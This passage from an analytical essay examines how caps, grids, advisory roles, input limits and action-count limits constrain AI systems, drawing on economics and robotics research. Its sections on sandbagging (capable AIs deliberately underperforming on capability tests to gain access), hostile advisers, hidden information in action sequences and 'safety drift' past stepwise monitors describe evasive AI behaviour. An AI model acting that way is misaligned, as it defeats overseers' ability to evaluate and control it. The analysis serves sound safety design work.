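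The AI's error on a grid is its bias, b, plus a rounding error. Rounding moves the discount up as often as down, so the average error stays at b, but the added scatter raises the expected loss to b² + h²/12 for a step of h. If the company instead bans a single stretch of width g in the middle of the range, an AI whose target falls inside the gap moves to the nearer end. The average error again stays the same, and the expected loss rises by g³/12. Holmström proved that with a uniform θ, squared loss and a constant bias, no set of permitted actions beats an unbroken interval.

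The company might try rounding the AI's requests down instead of to the nearest value. If the AI kept requesting θ + 0.05, the resulting action would be within 0.05 of θ, and the loss would fall to 0.00083. But once the AI learns with the rounding in place, it will request 0.4 whenever it wants 0.4, and the loss will return to 0.0033. Ball and Gao note that offering a set of actions is equivalent to committing to a fixed rule for turning the agent's messages into actions, so no fixed adjustment of the requests can beat the best permitted set.

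The table repeats the calculation for larger biases. Its grid continues past 1, so that no upper limit affects the comparison.

| What the company permits | b = 0.05 | b = 0.25 | b = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: everyone gets 0.5 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 |
| Any value | 0.0025 | 0.0625 | 0.1600 |
| Any value up to 1 − b | 0.0023 | 0.0417 | 0.0747 |
| Multiples of 0.1 | 0.0033 | 0.0633 | 0.1608 |

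Unlike rounding, a cap corrects a steady bias, but only for the subscribers it affects. With a bias of 0.05, the cap affects a tenth of subscribers and reduces the expected loss by about 7 per cent. With a bias of 0.4, it more than halves the loss from free choice, but the result is hardly better than giving everyone the same discount. With a bias of 0.5, the best cap is 0.5 and the AI always picks it, so the company might as well set the discount itself. The AI that offered every subscriber the largest discount it could is an extreme case of this, since the company can learn nothing about the subscribers from its choices, whatever the cap.

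### When gaps are worth having

Gaps can help when the assumptions of the standard case fail. For example, if high values of θ are rarer than low ones, a gap moves more of the AI's choices down than up, which offsets part of its bias. But the decline has to be very steep. Ball and Gao's condition implies that, with a constant bias, an interval remains best unless the density of θ somewhere falls at a rate that would shrink it by a factor of about 2.7 over a distance equal to the bias, which is half a percentage point in the discount example.

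The case for gaps is stronger when the AI reacts too weakly to what it knows. *Communication in Settings with No Transfers* (Melumad and Shibano, 1991) showed that with enough disagreement, the best decision rule jumps from one action to another. *Generalized Delegation* (Amador, Bagwell and Carpizo, 2025) restates the conditions. If the principal's ideal action changes more than twice as fast as the agent's, and the two ideals cross inside the range, the principal should permit exactly two actions, both more extreme than anything the agent would choose for itself.

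Suppose the AI wants to set the action equal to θ, while the company wants 3θ − 1. They agree only at θ = 0.5, and the company wants the action to change three times as much with θ. If the company permits only −0.25 and 1.25, the AI picks the lower value when θ is below 0.5 and the higher one otherwise. These values are also the averages of what the company wants in the two halves. The expected loss is 0.19, compared with 0.33 if the AI chooses freely and 0.75 if the company picks one action for all cases. Two options beat free choice here because they force the AI to respond more strongly to θ than it otherwise would.

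Amador and colleagues also work out a case where the set of permitted actions has a gap in the middle. The principal wants 0 for most low values of θ and 1 for most high ones, with a quick transition between them, while the agent wants θ itself. If the transition runs from 0.375 to 0.625, the principal should ban every action between about 0.07 and 0.93 and let the agent choose freely outside that range. A designer might want such a set for decisions where half measures are the worst outcome.

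Ball and Gao give a different reason for banning some values. In their model, the agent starts out not knowing θ, and learning it takes effort. An uninformed agent with a bias of 0.05 would choose 0.55, its best guess. If the principal bans the values around 0.55, an uninformed agent has to settle for a worse choice, so it has more reason to learn θ. When the bias is small enough, the best set of allowed values has such a gap as well as a cap. This could matter for an AI whose score penalizes long computation, since it may otherwise skip the subscriber's record and offer everyone the same middling discount.

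These cases differ from the standard one roughly in how far the two sides agree. In *Optimal delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek (2008) characterize the best set for a much wider range of biases and find that an interval is best when the agent's preferences are close enough to the principal's.

None of these models contains anything like the billing error at 17.35 per cent. Their agents' preferred actions shift smoothly with θ, whereas an AI that has found the error would choose the same exact discount for every subscriber, and removing that one value restores its ordinary behaviour. The theory's case against grids therefore concerns an AI whose goal is slightly wrong. A company worried about both problems could permit only 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, which is both a grid and a cap. Its expected loss in the standard case would be 0.0031, about 0.0008 more than with the cap alone, in exchange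 for whatever protection the gaps give against flaws at exact values.

### Caps when nobody knows the bias

The best cap in the standard case depends on the AI's bias, b, which the company is unlikely to know. Suppose the bias is equally likely to be 0 or 0.1, so that its average is still 0.05. The expected loss from free choice doubles to 0.005, because squaring the error gives the larger bias more weight. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, write this loss as the square of the average bias plus its variance. The best single cap falls from 0.95 to about 0.93, so a company should set a stricter cap when it is less certain of the AI's bias, even if its average estimate is the same.

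Bergemann and colleagues also ask whether testing the AI first would help. In their model, an AI of capability c can take any action up to c. The designer knows how the AI's bias depends on c but doesn't know c itself, so the designer tests the AI and sets the cap according to its score. A capable AI can deliberately do badly on the test (sandbagging), but a weak one can't score above its ability.

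The test's usefulness depends on how bias varies with capability. In one of the paper's examples, the bias is 0.4c − 0.1, so stronger AIs are more biased. If the designer could see capability directly, it would cap an AI with c = 1 at 0.7 and one with c = 0.8 at 0.78. The stronger AI would therefore gain by deliberately scoring 0.8. The only schedules that don't reward this sandbagging are those in which the cap never falls as the score rises, and the best of them is a single cap for every AI, which makes the test useless. If capability is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, that cap is about 0.75.

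In another example, the bias is 0.5 − 0.4c, so stronger AIs are better aligned. The ideal cap is 0.9 for an AI with c = 1 and 0.8 for one with c = 0.8. The stronger AI has no reason to hide its ability and the weaker one can't fake greater ability, so the designer does as well as if it could see capability directly. If the bias is worst at middling capability, the best schedule gives a range of middling AIs the same cap and relaxes it for those that prove themselves very capable.

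These results are awkward for AI companies, several of which apply stricter conditions to models that score higher on tests of dangerous capabilities. Bergemann and colleagues point out that if a lower score leads to more access, a capable model has an incentive to underperform, and experimenters have seen models do so when told that a high score would lead to restrictions. The paper's own model is highly simplified. It considers only caps, which aren't always the best permitted sets, though they came close in the paper's simulations. It also assumes that the designer knows how bias varies with capability, which nobody currently does.

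### An AI that only advises

The company could keep the decision and ask the AI for a recommendation. If a manager believed the AI's figure, the AI would add 0.05 to it. A manager who expected this would subtract 0.05, and the AI would then have reason to add more. Only vague advice remains believable. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that in equilibrium the adviser divides the range of possible values into intervals and in effect reports only which interval contains the true value.

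In the standard case, each interval has to be 4b wider than the one below it, since otherwise the AI would want to exaggerate when θ is close to a boundary. With b = 0.05, each is 0.2 wider than the last. Three intervals fit between 0 and 1, with widths of 0.13, 0.33 and 0.53. A fourth would not fit, because even if the lowest had no width, the other three would need 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.2. So the AI can say at most "low", "middle" or "high", and the manager responds with discounts of 0.07, 0.30 and 0.73. The AI has no reason to lie. At the upper boundary, θ = 0.467, for example, it would like a discount of 0.517, which is halfway between 0.30 and 0.73, so it is indifferent between reporting "middle" and "high".

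The expected loss is 0.0159, about six times the loss from letting the AI choose freely. The advice comes in tiers because the manager has reason to doubt the AI, so only coarse information gets through. Nobody imposed these tiers, and they don't protect the company. If the AI's bias is small and steady, the company does better to let the AI decide, preferably with a cap.

A decision-maker may prefer to keep the decision if the AI could be actively hostile. *Robust Trust* (Dworczak and Smolin, 2026) considers an adviser that is truthful with a known probability and otherwise tries to do as much harm as possible. The best policy against the worst case is to accept moderate advice as given and treat extreme advice as if it were less extreme. When the adviser is estimating the probability that a statement is true, the decision-maker trusts any report within an interval around their own initial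 estimate. If that interval runs from 20 to 80 per cent, a report of 99 per cent counts as 80. This puts a cap at each end and keeps full precision between them, whereas Crawford and Sobel's adviser is vague everywhere. If the adviser is less than 50 per cent likely to be truthful, the interval shrinks to nothing and the decision-maker should ignore the advice. With more than two possible states of the world, advice can be worth using even when the adviser is much less likely to be truthful.

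### Limiting what the AI knows

A designer must also decide which decisions to delegate to the AI. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) show that delegating every possible decision requires near-perfect alignment, while delegating one particular kind of decision can be worthwhile despite considerable misalignment. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2026) work out which kinds of decision to delegate when an AI may be either fully aligned or fully hostile.

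In this example, an AI decides which patients receive a risky treatment. Treating a patient is worth 1 if they benefit and −1 if they are harmed, and leaving a patient untreated is worth 0. For each group of patients, such as an age group, the designer knows what share would benefit but not which patients. A hostile AI can only treat or not treat each patient, so it does harm through its choice of whom to treat.

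One safeguard is to fix the share of each group that the AI must treat, which is easy to audit. The other is to limit how much the AI's inputs can reveal about any patient's chance of benefiting, for example by withholding some data or making it coarser. The designer then compares the best case, in which the AI is aligned and the data are as useful as the limits allow, with the worst case, in which the AI is hostile and uses the data to do harm.

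A designer has 18 patients aged 18 to 39, of whom 8 would benefit from treatment and 10 would be harmed. Without the AI, the designer would treat nobody and score 0. If the designer doesn't restrict the AI's inputs and has it treat 8 patients, an aligned AI may find the 8 who benefit and score 8, but a hostile one may pick 8 who are harmed and score −8. Treating fewer patients shrinks both figures equally. Fudenberg and Liang prove that whenever inputs are unrestricted, each unit the designer gains in the best case is matched by a unit lost in the worst case. Fixing the treatment rate therefore limits the possible gain and the possible loss without improving the ratio between them.

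Fixing the treatment rate still limits the harm a hostile AI can do. In an earlier version of the model, by Fudenberg and Liang (2025), the AI reported how likely patients were to benefit, and the designer treated those for whom treatment looked worthwhile. A hostile AI could therefore also influence how many patients were treated. If 40 per cent of patients needed treatment, it could get the other 60 per cent treated instead. With the rate fixed at 40 per cent, it can harm at most 40 per cent of patients.

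Restricting the AI's inputs changes the ratio of best-case gain to worst-case loss. Suppose the inputs can show that a patient is certain to benefit, but can never show that a patient's chance of benefiting is below one third. The designer now has the AI treat 3 of the 18 patients. In the best case all 3 benefit, for a score of 3. In the worst case the AI picks the least promising patients it can identify, but 1 in 3 of them still benefits, for a score of 1 − 2 = −1. The ratio is therefore 3 to 1. A cautious designer who gives the worst case a weight of 5/8 and the best case 3/8 would accept this arrangement, which has a weighted score of 0.5, but would reject the AI with unrestricted inputs, which has a weighted score of −2.

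The limit deliberately applies to only one kind of information in each group of patients. In a group where treatment usually fails, the designer should not restrict the information an aligned AI needs to find patients who would benefit, but may limit the information a hostile AI would need to find those who would be harmed. In a group where treatment usually works, the designer would treat everyone by default, so the AI's useful task is to find the exceptions. There the designer should let the inputs identify patients who would be harmed, and limit how clearly they identify those who would benefit.

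Fudenberg and Liang also find that the groups most worth delegating are those with success rates closest to one half. The table uses their three age groups. The last column shows how much weight the designer must put on the worst case before they should stop relying on the AI, calculated from Fudenberg and Liang's model with the best input limits for each group.

| Age group | Share who benefit | Without the AI | Stop relying on it at a weight of |
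|---|---|---|---|
| 18–39 | 4/9 | Treat nobody | 0.90 |
| 40–75 | 7/10 | Treat everybody | 0.71 |
| Over 75 | 1/10 | Treat nobody | 0.56 |

With unrestricted inputs, the figure would be 0.50 for all three groups. Input limits therefore help most where the outcome is most uncertain. They do little for the oldest group, because when only 1 patient in 10 benefits, the designer can't guarantee that the patients a hostile AI selects are any more likely to benefit.

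An AI that optimizes a flawed proxy is usually neither fully aligned nor fully hostile, and Fudenberg and Liang leave the cases in between for later work. They also assume the designer can find inputs that meet any desired limit on what they reveal, and leave open how to derive such limits from real data. In the discount example, the company might hide how long each person has subscribed so that the AI can't single out loyal customers for the full price. But an old payment method or an early account number may reveal nearly the same thing, and the more capable the AI is, the harder it is to be sure that the remaining data don't reveal it.

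## What coarse choices cost in capability

Coarsening also restricts an AI whose goal is exactly the company's. In the standard delegation case, with θ spread evenly from 0 to 1 and squared loss, an unbiased AI that can choose freely always picks θ, and the company loses nothing. Restricting the AI to the best single discount for everyone raises the average loss to 1/12.

If the range is divided into K equal tiers and only the middle value of each is allowed, the loss from rounding to these values is 1/(12K²), by the earlier formula for grids. The tiers therefore keep 1 − 1/K² of the value of free choice, which is 75 per cent for two tiers, 96 per cent for five and 99 per cent for ten.

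Economists have found similar results in other settings. In 1989 Robert Wilson showed that when a supplier rations a scarce good, such as electricity, by priority class, the loss from having only n classes shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n². In 2002 Preston McAfee studied how to pair members of two groups when the best of one should go with the best of the other. He found that, under fairly general conditions, sorting each group into just "high" and "low" captures at least half of the gain from perfect ranking over random pairing.

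The formula assumes that the permitted values are in the best places, the midpoints of equal intervals. If the company permits only the two ends of the range, 0 and 1, the error is spread evenly between 0 and 0.5 and the expected loss is 1/12, so the two options are worth no more than a single discount of 0.5. In general, K evenly spaced values that include both ends keep 1 − 1/(K − 1)², so four of them keep 89 per cent, compared with 94 per cent for four midpoints.

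Assuming squared loss also favours coarse choices, because it barely penalizes small errors. In practice, a subscriber offered slightly too little may leave. Suppose the smallest discount that would keep a subscriber is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 25 per cent, and the AI knows what it is. With free choice, the company earns $12.50 per subscriber on average. With the best single discount, 12.5 per cent, half of subscribers renew and the company earns $6.25. If the AI can offer 5, 10, 15 or 20 per cent and picks the smallest that works, the company earns $10, which keeps 60 per cent of the gain from free choice over a single discount.

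| Number of tiers | Value of free choice kept: squared loss | Value of free choice kept: smallest discount that works |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 33% |
| 4 | 94% | 60% |
| 5 | 96% | 67% |
| 10 | 99% | 82% |
| 20 | 99.8% | 90% |

Doubling the number of tiers cuts the loss to a quarter in the first case but only to about half in the second. A company that has to clear a threshold for each customer therefore needs many more tiers than the 1 − 1/K² formula suggests.

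### Several quantities at once

A menu needs far more items to keep the same share of the value of free choice when the AI sets several quantities. If it sets ten, such as a discount, a contract length and a payment date, a menu with five levels of each needs 5¹⁰ items, or about 9.8 million. A menu of 1,024 items would keep practically all the value of free choice for one quantity, but for ten it allows only two levels of each and keeps 75 per cent, even under squared loss.

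An AI can avoid searching such a menu by choosing each quantity separately, which means comparing only 50 levels in all. But there are still 9.8 million possible combinations, too many for the company's staff to inspect.

In the 1950s, the cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby described a related limit, the law of requisite variety. Suppose a building faces 12 kinds of weather, and each heater setting produces a different indoor temperature in each kind. Each setting can then produce 20 degrees in at most one kind of weather. With four settings, the controller can reach 20 degrees, or any other given temperature, in at most four kinds. Over all 12 kinds, the building will therefore have at least three different temperatures, however the controller chooses among its settings.

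The limit is less strict for a controller that acts repeatedly. A heater that can only be on or off can keep a room close to almost any temperature if the controller switches it often enough, because the room averages out the bursts of heat. A controller can also use switching to get around tiers meant as a safeguard. Most experiments on coarse actions involve controllers that act repeatedly.

### Robots that use only extreme actions

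In *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* (2021), Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues took four learning algorithms that normally choose any value within a range and limited them to the minimum or the maximum, which engineers call bang-bang control. They tested the algorithms on eight tasks with simulated bodies, such as making a humanoid walk or a four-legged robot run. On most tasks, the restricted versions did about as well as the unrestricted ones.

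The unrestricted AIs also tended to choose extreme actions on their own. Seyde and colleagues explain this with a result from control theory. At each moment, the part of the long-run score that depends on the action a is k × a − c(a), where a lies between −1 and 1, k measures how much a push helps just then, and c is the cost of pushing. The best action depends on that cost:

- If pushing is free, the best action is 1 when k is positive and −1 when it is negative.
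- If the cost is the size of a, the best action is 0 unless k is above 1 or below −1, and then it is an extreme.
- If the cost is a², the best action is k/2, up to the limits, so intermediate values are useful.

Most of the tasks did not penalize force, so limiting the AI to extreme actions reduced its performance little. One task that did penalize force was swinging a pole upright on a cart and balancing it. The bang-bang AI succeeded, but it had to keep shoving the cart at full strength to hold the pole up, and it was penalized for every shove. The unrestricted AI used extreme pushes to swing the pole up and almost none once it was balanced.

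The small loss of capability in these experiments is therefore partly a result of how they were scored. On a real robot, constant switching wastes energy and wears out the parts, and a score that omits both will make extreme actions seem to have no drawbacks. *Higher-Order Action Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that frequent on-off cycling also raises energy use in heating and cooling equipment. With a penalty on abrupt changes in its actions, the AI in that paper switched a building's equipment 60 per cent less often while keeping a competitive score.

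Seyde, Werner and colleagues (2024), in *Growing Q-Networks*, tried to combine the benefits of coarse and fine control. Their AI started with two values for each joint or motor and moved to three, five and then nine during training. They penalized the square of each action so that smoothness mattered. The AI ended with better scores than one that always had two values, and explored better than one that had nine from the start. Its movements were at least as smooth as those of a standard AI with continuous actions, which failed to learn the humanoid tasks at all.

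An AI limited to two values did badly when it set a robot arm's speed instead of its acceleration. An arm's mass smooths out jerky accelerations, but nothing smooths a jerky speed command in the same way. On these tasks, an AI whose set of values grew from 9 to 65 did better than one fixed at 9 and about as well as the continuous one. How coarse a grid can be depends on what happens between the command and its effect. The discount example has no such smoothing, since each subscriber gets one offer and either accepts it or doesn't.

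The more recent *Selective Growing Q-Networks (SGQN)* tested a method that grows from three values to nine against the 2024 method and a bang-bang AI, with scores out of 1,000.

| Task | Quantities the AI sets | Extremes only | Growing from 2 to 9 values | Growing from 3 to 9 values (SGQN) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher Easy | 2 | 959 | 966 | 962 |
| Reacher Hard | 2 | 943 | 953 | 951 |
| Hopper Hop | 4 | 203 | 174 | 257 |
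| Fish Swim | 5 | 485 | 561 | 715 |
| Cheetah Run | 6 | 648 | 603 | 788 |
| Walker Run | 6 | 738 | 585 | 713 |
| Walker Walk | 6 | 967 | 948 | 957 |
| Quadruped Walk | 12 | 812 | 739 | 924 |

The bang-bang AI was the best of the three, or within about 1 per cent of the best, on both Reacher tasks and both Walker tasks, but it did much worse on the other four. The gaps don't measure how much coarseness lowers scores, however, because the methods differ in other ways. For example, SGQN updated its network after every step, while the 2024 method did so after every eighth step. An AI with a fixed grid of three values scored only 172 on Cheetah Run, far below the one with two, and the extra option can hardly be the reason.

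### Why a smaller set can improve performance

SGQN's own variations are more informative because each changes only one thing. In one, the AI had all nine values from the start instead of beginning with fewer and adding more. The average score fell from 927 to 818 on Quadruped Walk and from 713 to 684 on Walker Run, but hardly changed on Fish Swim or Hopper Hop. The two declines came from three failed training runs out of ten. Most runs that started with nine values did as well as those that started with fewer, so starting with few options made learning more reliable but didn't improve the final controller.

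An untrained AI tries actions more or less at random. When it has many fine-grained options, most of its choices are small and partly cancel out, so it stays near its starting point. Extreme actions take it further. Seyde and colleagues tested this on walking and running tasks that gave points only for good performance and deducted points for effort. The unrestricted AI learned to stand still, which avoided the deductions. The "bang-bang" AI, which could choose only extreme actions, couldn't stand still, so it discovered how to earn points.

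Kanervisto and colleagues give examples from video games. In the platform game Obstacle Tower, AIs that could move backwards learned more slowly because at first they kept undoing their steps. In Doom, replacing the turn buttons with a continuous mouse prevented an AI from learning anything but the simplest scenario. In a StarCraft II exercise where the AI had to train as many soldiers as possible, removing unnecessary actions greatly raised the final score. The winner of a Minecraft competition had reduced the game's controls to ten actions, while the runner-up used 216.

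But removing actions lowered some scores. In the harder Doom scenarios, AIs did better with more buttons. The smallest set let the player turn left but not right, so the AI had to turn almost all the way round to look slightly to the right. On six Atari games, the size of the action set made no clear difference overall. Kanervisto and colleagues advise programmers to start with only the necessary actions and, once the AI can learn, to add others back if it needs them.

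That advice poses a problem for safety. An action set that starts small and then grows gives most of the learning benefit, but the finished AI has fine control again, along with any narrow exploits that fine control allows. A company that keeps the set small for protection also gets the learning benefit, but its trained AI loses whatever performance the missing options would have added.

Some of the measured effects come more from the learning algorithm than from the options available. *When Does Deep RL Beat Calibrated Baselines?* (2026) had AIs decide how many copies of a program to run as demand changed. The number had to be whole, so every AI had the same options. But algorithms that output any number and had it rounded missed their service targets 10 to 100 times as often as those that chose directly from a list. A change too small to alter the rounded number has no effect, so it gives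 the algorithm no information about which direction is better. The training was also short, which may account for part of the gap.

Limits on actions can hamper learning in a similar way. Many popular algorithms improve an action through small changes that raise its estimated value. *Actor-Free Continuous Control via Structurally Maximizable Q-Functions* (2025) found that these algorithms struggle when safety bounds restrict the permitted actions, because they get stuck on choices that are only locally best. The paper's own algorithm, which compares a set of candidate actions, consistently did better under such restrictions. A designer who uses only one algorithm to measure how much a limit reduces capability may therefore be measuring that algorithm's weakness.

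Aljalbout and colleagues ran into this with a real robot arm. The arm needs a rate limiter, which prevents sudden changes in its commands. When they put the same limiter into the simulation used for training, learning got much worse. They think this is because the effect of an action then depended on earlier commands that the AI couldn't observe. So they trained without the limiter and added it on the real arm, along with a filter that smooths out rapid changes. This kept the arm within its limits, but the real arm then behaved differently from the simulated one the AI had learned to control.

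### How many values robots need

Recent work on robots has mostly tested whether rounding hurts performance at all. Yi, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Discrete Actions Make Good Continuous Controllers?*, trained a model to control an arm from camera images and written instructions. One version output exact numbers, and another chose among 512 values for each coordinate. They also varied whether the model produced its plan in a single pass or refined it over several. The table gives the share of simulated kitchen tasks each version completed.

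| How the model plans | Exact numbers | 512 values |
|---|---|---|
| In a single pass | 38.8% | 27.1% |
| In a single pass, with guidance | Not tested | 49.2% |
| With repeated refinement | 52.7% | 53.9% |

The low score of 27.1 per cent arose because the model chose each part of the plan separately, not because the grid was too coarse. With 512 values, the grid loses less than a thousandth of 1 per cent by the 1 − 1/K² formula. But a plan covers 24 moments with seven numbers each, so the model makes 168 separate choices. If an arm can pass an obstacle by going left and up or right and down, separate choices may combine into left and down and hit the obstacle. Guidance reduces such mismatches by shifting the model's choices towards values that fit its observations. Refinement also reduces them, because later passes can take the earlier choices into account.

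An AI that picks one tier for each of several quantities may make choices that are sensible separately but bad together, such as a discount and a contract length that combine into a bad offer. Having the AI consider the combination fixes this without reducing safety, whereas finer tiers wouldn't help.

Yi and colleagues also found discrete actions competitive on a real robot, which had to throw bottles into bins, open pen caps and turn a mug upright. Earlier comparisons that they review had mixed results. In one, 512 values did worse than exact numbers on one set of tasks and better on another. A coarser grid also worked on OpenAI's robot hand, Dactyl, which used only 11 values for each coordinate.

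Three other studies varied the number of values or actions directly:

- *Dynin-Robotics* (2026) tested a robot model with 16, 32 and 64 values for each quantity. With 32, it completed 49.6 per cent of familiar tasks and 47.3 per cent of unfamiliar ones, and it did worse with either 16 or 64. The model had already trained with 256 values, so each change also required it to relearn what its outputs meant.
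- *Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control* (2026) compared grids on 14 difficult tasks for a simulated humanoid. The best average came with 31 values, and 41 brought no further gain. In a separate test on three easier tasks, the number hardly mattered for standing and walking, but 41 values did best for running.
- *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space* (2025) selected between 3 and 20 forces from a list of 501 for pushing a cart. The short lists earned almost the same reward as the full one. But the AI could distinguish only 125 situations, so it had little use for 501 different responses.

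For controlling physical machines, these results suggest that coarse actions lose little capability once each quantity has somewhere between about ten and a few dozen values, and that as few as two can be enough if the machine smooths out the commands. Grids this coarse can be useful as a safeguard, because even one with 32 values misses most exploits that need an exact number. The whole action space is still large, though, since 32 values for each of seven quantities make about 34 billion combinations at every moment.

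Coarse values can also make training less predictable. *Flow Matching for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Actions* (2026) used 256 action levels on simulated walking and running tasks. Average scores were competitive, but several methods' scores varied widely between runs, because a slight change in a policy can switch it to a completely different action. A method that learned with continuous actions and rounded them afterwards had a higher average than the paper's own method, which learned with the levels, so rounding afterwards may preserve more capability.

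### Language models with fewer ways to act

Unlike a robot's actions, those of a language-model agent rarely lie on a scale, so they usually can't be rounded to the nearest permitted value. If no tool can "find every invoice from March and total them", for example, the agent has to build the result out of smaller steps.

An agent that can write a program can update the discounts of 100 subscribers with a loop of a few lines, but an agent whose only tool sets one discount at a time needs 100 calls. Each call is easier to check than a program, but an agent that gets each call right 99 per cent of the time will get all 100 right in only 37 per cent of attempts. CodeAct, a comparison from 2024, found that language models completed more tasks when they wrote short Python programs than when they called tools in a fixed format.

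A simpler interface can still help. SWE-agent, a software-repair system from the same year, gave a model special commands for viewing, searching and editing files. The model fixed more bugs with them than with an ordinary command line alone. The commands made useful actions easier to take but didn't shrink the action space, because the model could still use the command line.

Lu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Graphs*, obtained a similar gain by giving agents advice. They argue that agents choosing freely at each step lose track of their goals, use tools in the wrong order and repeat actions that don't work. Their system keeps a graph of procedures that shows which steps may follow each step, when to take them and what to avoid. At each step, a language model reads the nearby part of the graph and writes short advice, which the agent is free to ignore.

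With Claude Sonnet 4.6, success on a set of simulated household tasks rose from 86.6 to 93.3 per cent, and accuracy on a test of tool use rose from 61 to 67 per cent. Accuracy on questions that require several searches stayed at about 74.5 per cent. The margins of error for the two gains overlap, but across six benchmarks and four models, the graph came first or joint first in 21 of 24 comparisons with other ways of giving an agent guidance or memory.

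The system can also write the graph itself. It compares successful attempts with failed ones, proposes changes, and keeps them only if performance on separate tasks doesn't fall. Graphs that began almost empty eventually matched or beat those designed by people.

These agents kept all their options, so the gains show that a designer can stop an agent from wasting time on bad actions without removing them. For capability alone, advice is the better choice, since the agent can depart from it when a task requires something unusual. But it offers no protection against exploits, because an agent that finds one can ignore the advice.

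Strict limits on language-model agents have had much less consistent effects. The defences against prompt injection didn't measurably reduce some agents' performance but made others fail at tasks they could otherwise have completed. A robot with a coarse grid can usually get close to the intended movement and correct the error a moment later, but an agent often can't finish a task without the tool it needs.

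## Loopholes that coarse choices leave open

A robot can make up for a coarse grid by choosing repeatedly, but this also weakens the grid as a safeguard, because limiting each choice does not limit the combined effect of many choices.

### Averages over time

Suppose the company advertises one discount a day to new customers, and the AI can set it only to 0 or 10 per cent. If the AI chooses 10 per cent on 37 days out of 100, the average discount is 3.7 per cent, which it could not have set on any single day. In general, if the permitted values are h apart, the possible averages over n decisions are h/n apart. Over 100 days, that is a tenth of a percentage point.

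The AI can also stay close to 3.7 throughout the 100 days by comparing its running total with the total from a steady 3.7 and choosing 10 whenever it would otherwise fall more than 5 points behind. It then chooses 10 on days 2, 5, 7 and so on, and the two totals never differ by more than 5 points. *On mixed-integer optimal control with constrained total variation of the integer control* (Sager and Zeile, 2020) describes the general result for controls that can only be on or off. The largest gap between the switched control and the fine one shrinks in proportion to the time between decisions, so an AI that decided every hour could follow 3.7 about 24 times more closely.

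Mixing permitted values matters only if a flaw responds to averages. The billing error requires a single offer of exactly 17.35 per cent, which no mixture of 0 and 20 per cent offers can produce. But if a quarterly report mishandled one exact average discount, an AI with two permitted values could reach that average by mixing them. Room temperatures and total spending also respond to averages. The cleaning robot that tossed a coin reached in-between values in much the same way.

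One repair is to require a minimum time between switches, which engineers call a dwell time (*Parabolic optimal control problems with combinatorial switching constraints*, 2022). A dwell time limits the number of switches, and Sager and Zeile show that with such a limit the gap no longer disappears as the steps get shorter. If the discount can change only four times in 100 days, the AI's running total must at some point be about 50 points away from the total for a steady 3.7.

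The AI can still average 3.7 per cent over the whole period with a single change, by offering 10 per cent for 37 days and then nothing for 63. Fixed decision dates prevent this: if the AI can choose only on every tenth day, its 100-day average must be a whole number. Over 1,000 days, though, it could again average any multiple of 0.1.

The company could also set a budget for each period, such as at most 30 days at 10 per cent in every 100. This keeps the average at 3 per cent or below but, like any cap, still allows finer averages below the limit. The company therefore needs fixed dates if it is worried about exact averages, and the budget if it is worried about overspending.

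### Sequences of permitted actions

An AI that chooses among five options twenty times can follow 5²⁰ (about 95 trillion) different paths, far too many for people to inspect, even though they could inspect the five options in a minute. The sequence of permitted choices can also carry up to about 46 bits of hidden information.

*SafetyDrift* (2026) uses the term "safety drift" for the harm that results when every action in a sequence is safe in its immediate context but the sequence as a whole breaks a safety rule. In the paper's example, an agent reads an internal document that contains login details and then sends an email. Each action is fine on its own, but together they can leak the login details. A monitor that judges each step separately can't detect this, just as approving answers one at a time doesn't mean that pairs of them have been approved.

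The discount company could face a slower version of this problem. Its AI might offer 20 per cent to anyone who cancels, and each offer would look sensible because it wins back a customer. After a few years, subscribers would learn to cancel every time their renewal was due.

*AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (Osogami, 2025) proposes limiting how many actions an agent may take in a row without human involvement, to reduce the risk of catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. Existing rules often use the amount of computing power used in training to decide which systems need regulation, but this misses agents whose ability comes from long reasoning after training. Rules based on the state of the world are also hard to apply, because nobody can observe all of it or list everything that might lead to a catastrophe, while actions are easier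 to record.

The proposal assumes that developers have already removed actions that are dangerous on their own. An agent may then take T actions in a row once there is enough evidence that all sequences of T − 1 actions carry very low risk. After T actions, it must stop or consult a person. If that goes well for long enough, the limit can rise to T + 1. Developers would give a regulator a description of the permitted actions, the limit and how actions count towards it, and their evidence that shorter sequences are safe.

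When several agents work together, Osogami would count their actions jointly, using a graph that shows which actions led to which. This works if a central controller runs the agents or if they report their actions to one another. Osogami has no solution for agents that combine their actions without knowing it.

The main weakness is that trials provide limited evidence of safety. With five options there are about 1.9 × 10¹³ sequences of 19 actions, so a million trials would cover at most one in 19 million. Trials therefore show only that the paths this AI tends to take are safe, and a retrained AI may take others. They also would not reveal a harm that needs all 20 steps. The limit still guarantees that a person can intervene before a harmful plan of several hundred steps is complete, but this helps only if that person reviews the agent's past actions as well as its proposed next ones.

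A limit on length treats all actions alike. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) instead gives a whole task a safety budget and estimates at each step how much of it the proposed action might use in a bad case. If the estimate is no higher than the remaining budget, the action goes ahead, and the task then ends if the two are equal. If the estimate is higher, the system returns to its previous state, blocks that action and asks for another. After several failed attempts, for example three, it gives a safe standard reply and stops. This can catch safety drift only if the estimates take earlier steps into account, so that sending an email gets a higher estimate once the agent has read the login details.

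*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents that help run computer networks, lists further reasons for an agent to stop, including missing evidence and repeated contradictory observations. The agent also needs an acceptable way to stop. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) found that telling agents they could quit a task made them substantially safer and hardly less useful. This is consistent with the finding that models cheated less when they could flag a faulty test to a person.

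### Cases close to a boundary

Tiers often depend on a recorded number. Suppose the company permits a 20 per cent discount only for subscribers whose estimated risk of leaving is at least 50 per cent, and no more than 10 per cent for everyone else. If the AI helps to produce that estimate, it can win extra renewals by recording 50 when the honest estimate is 49. If the permitted discount rose smoothly with risk, adding one point to the estimate would gain the AI almost nothing.

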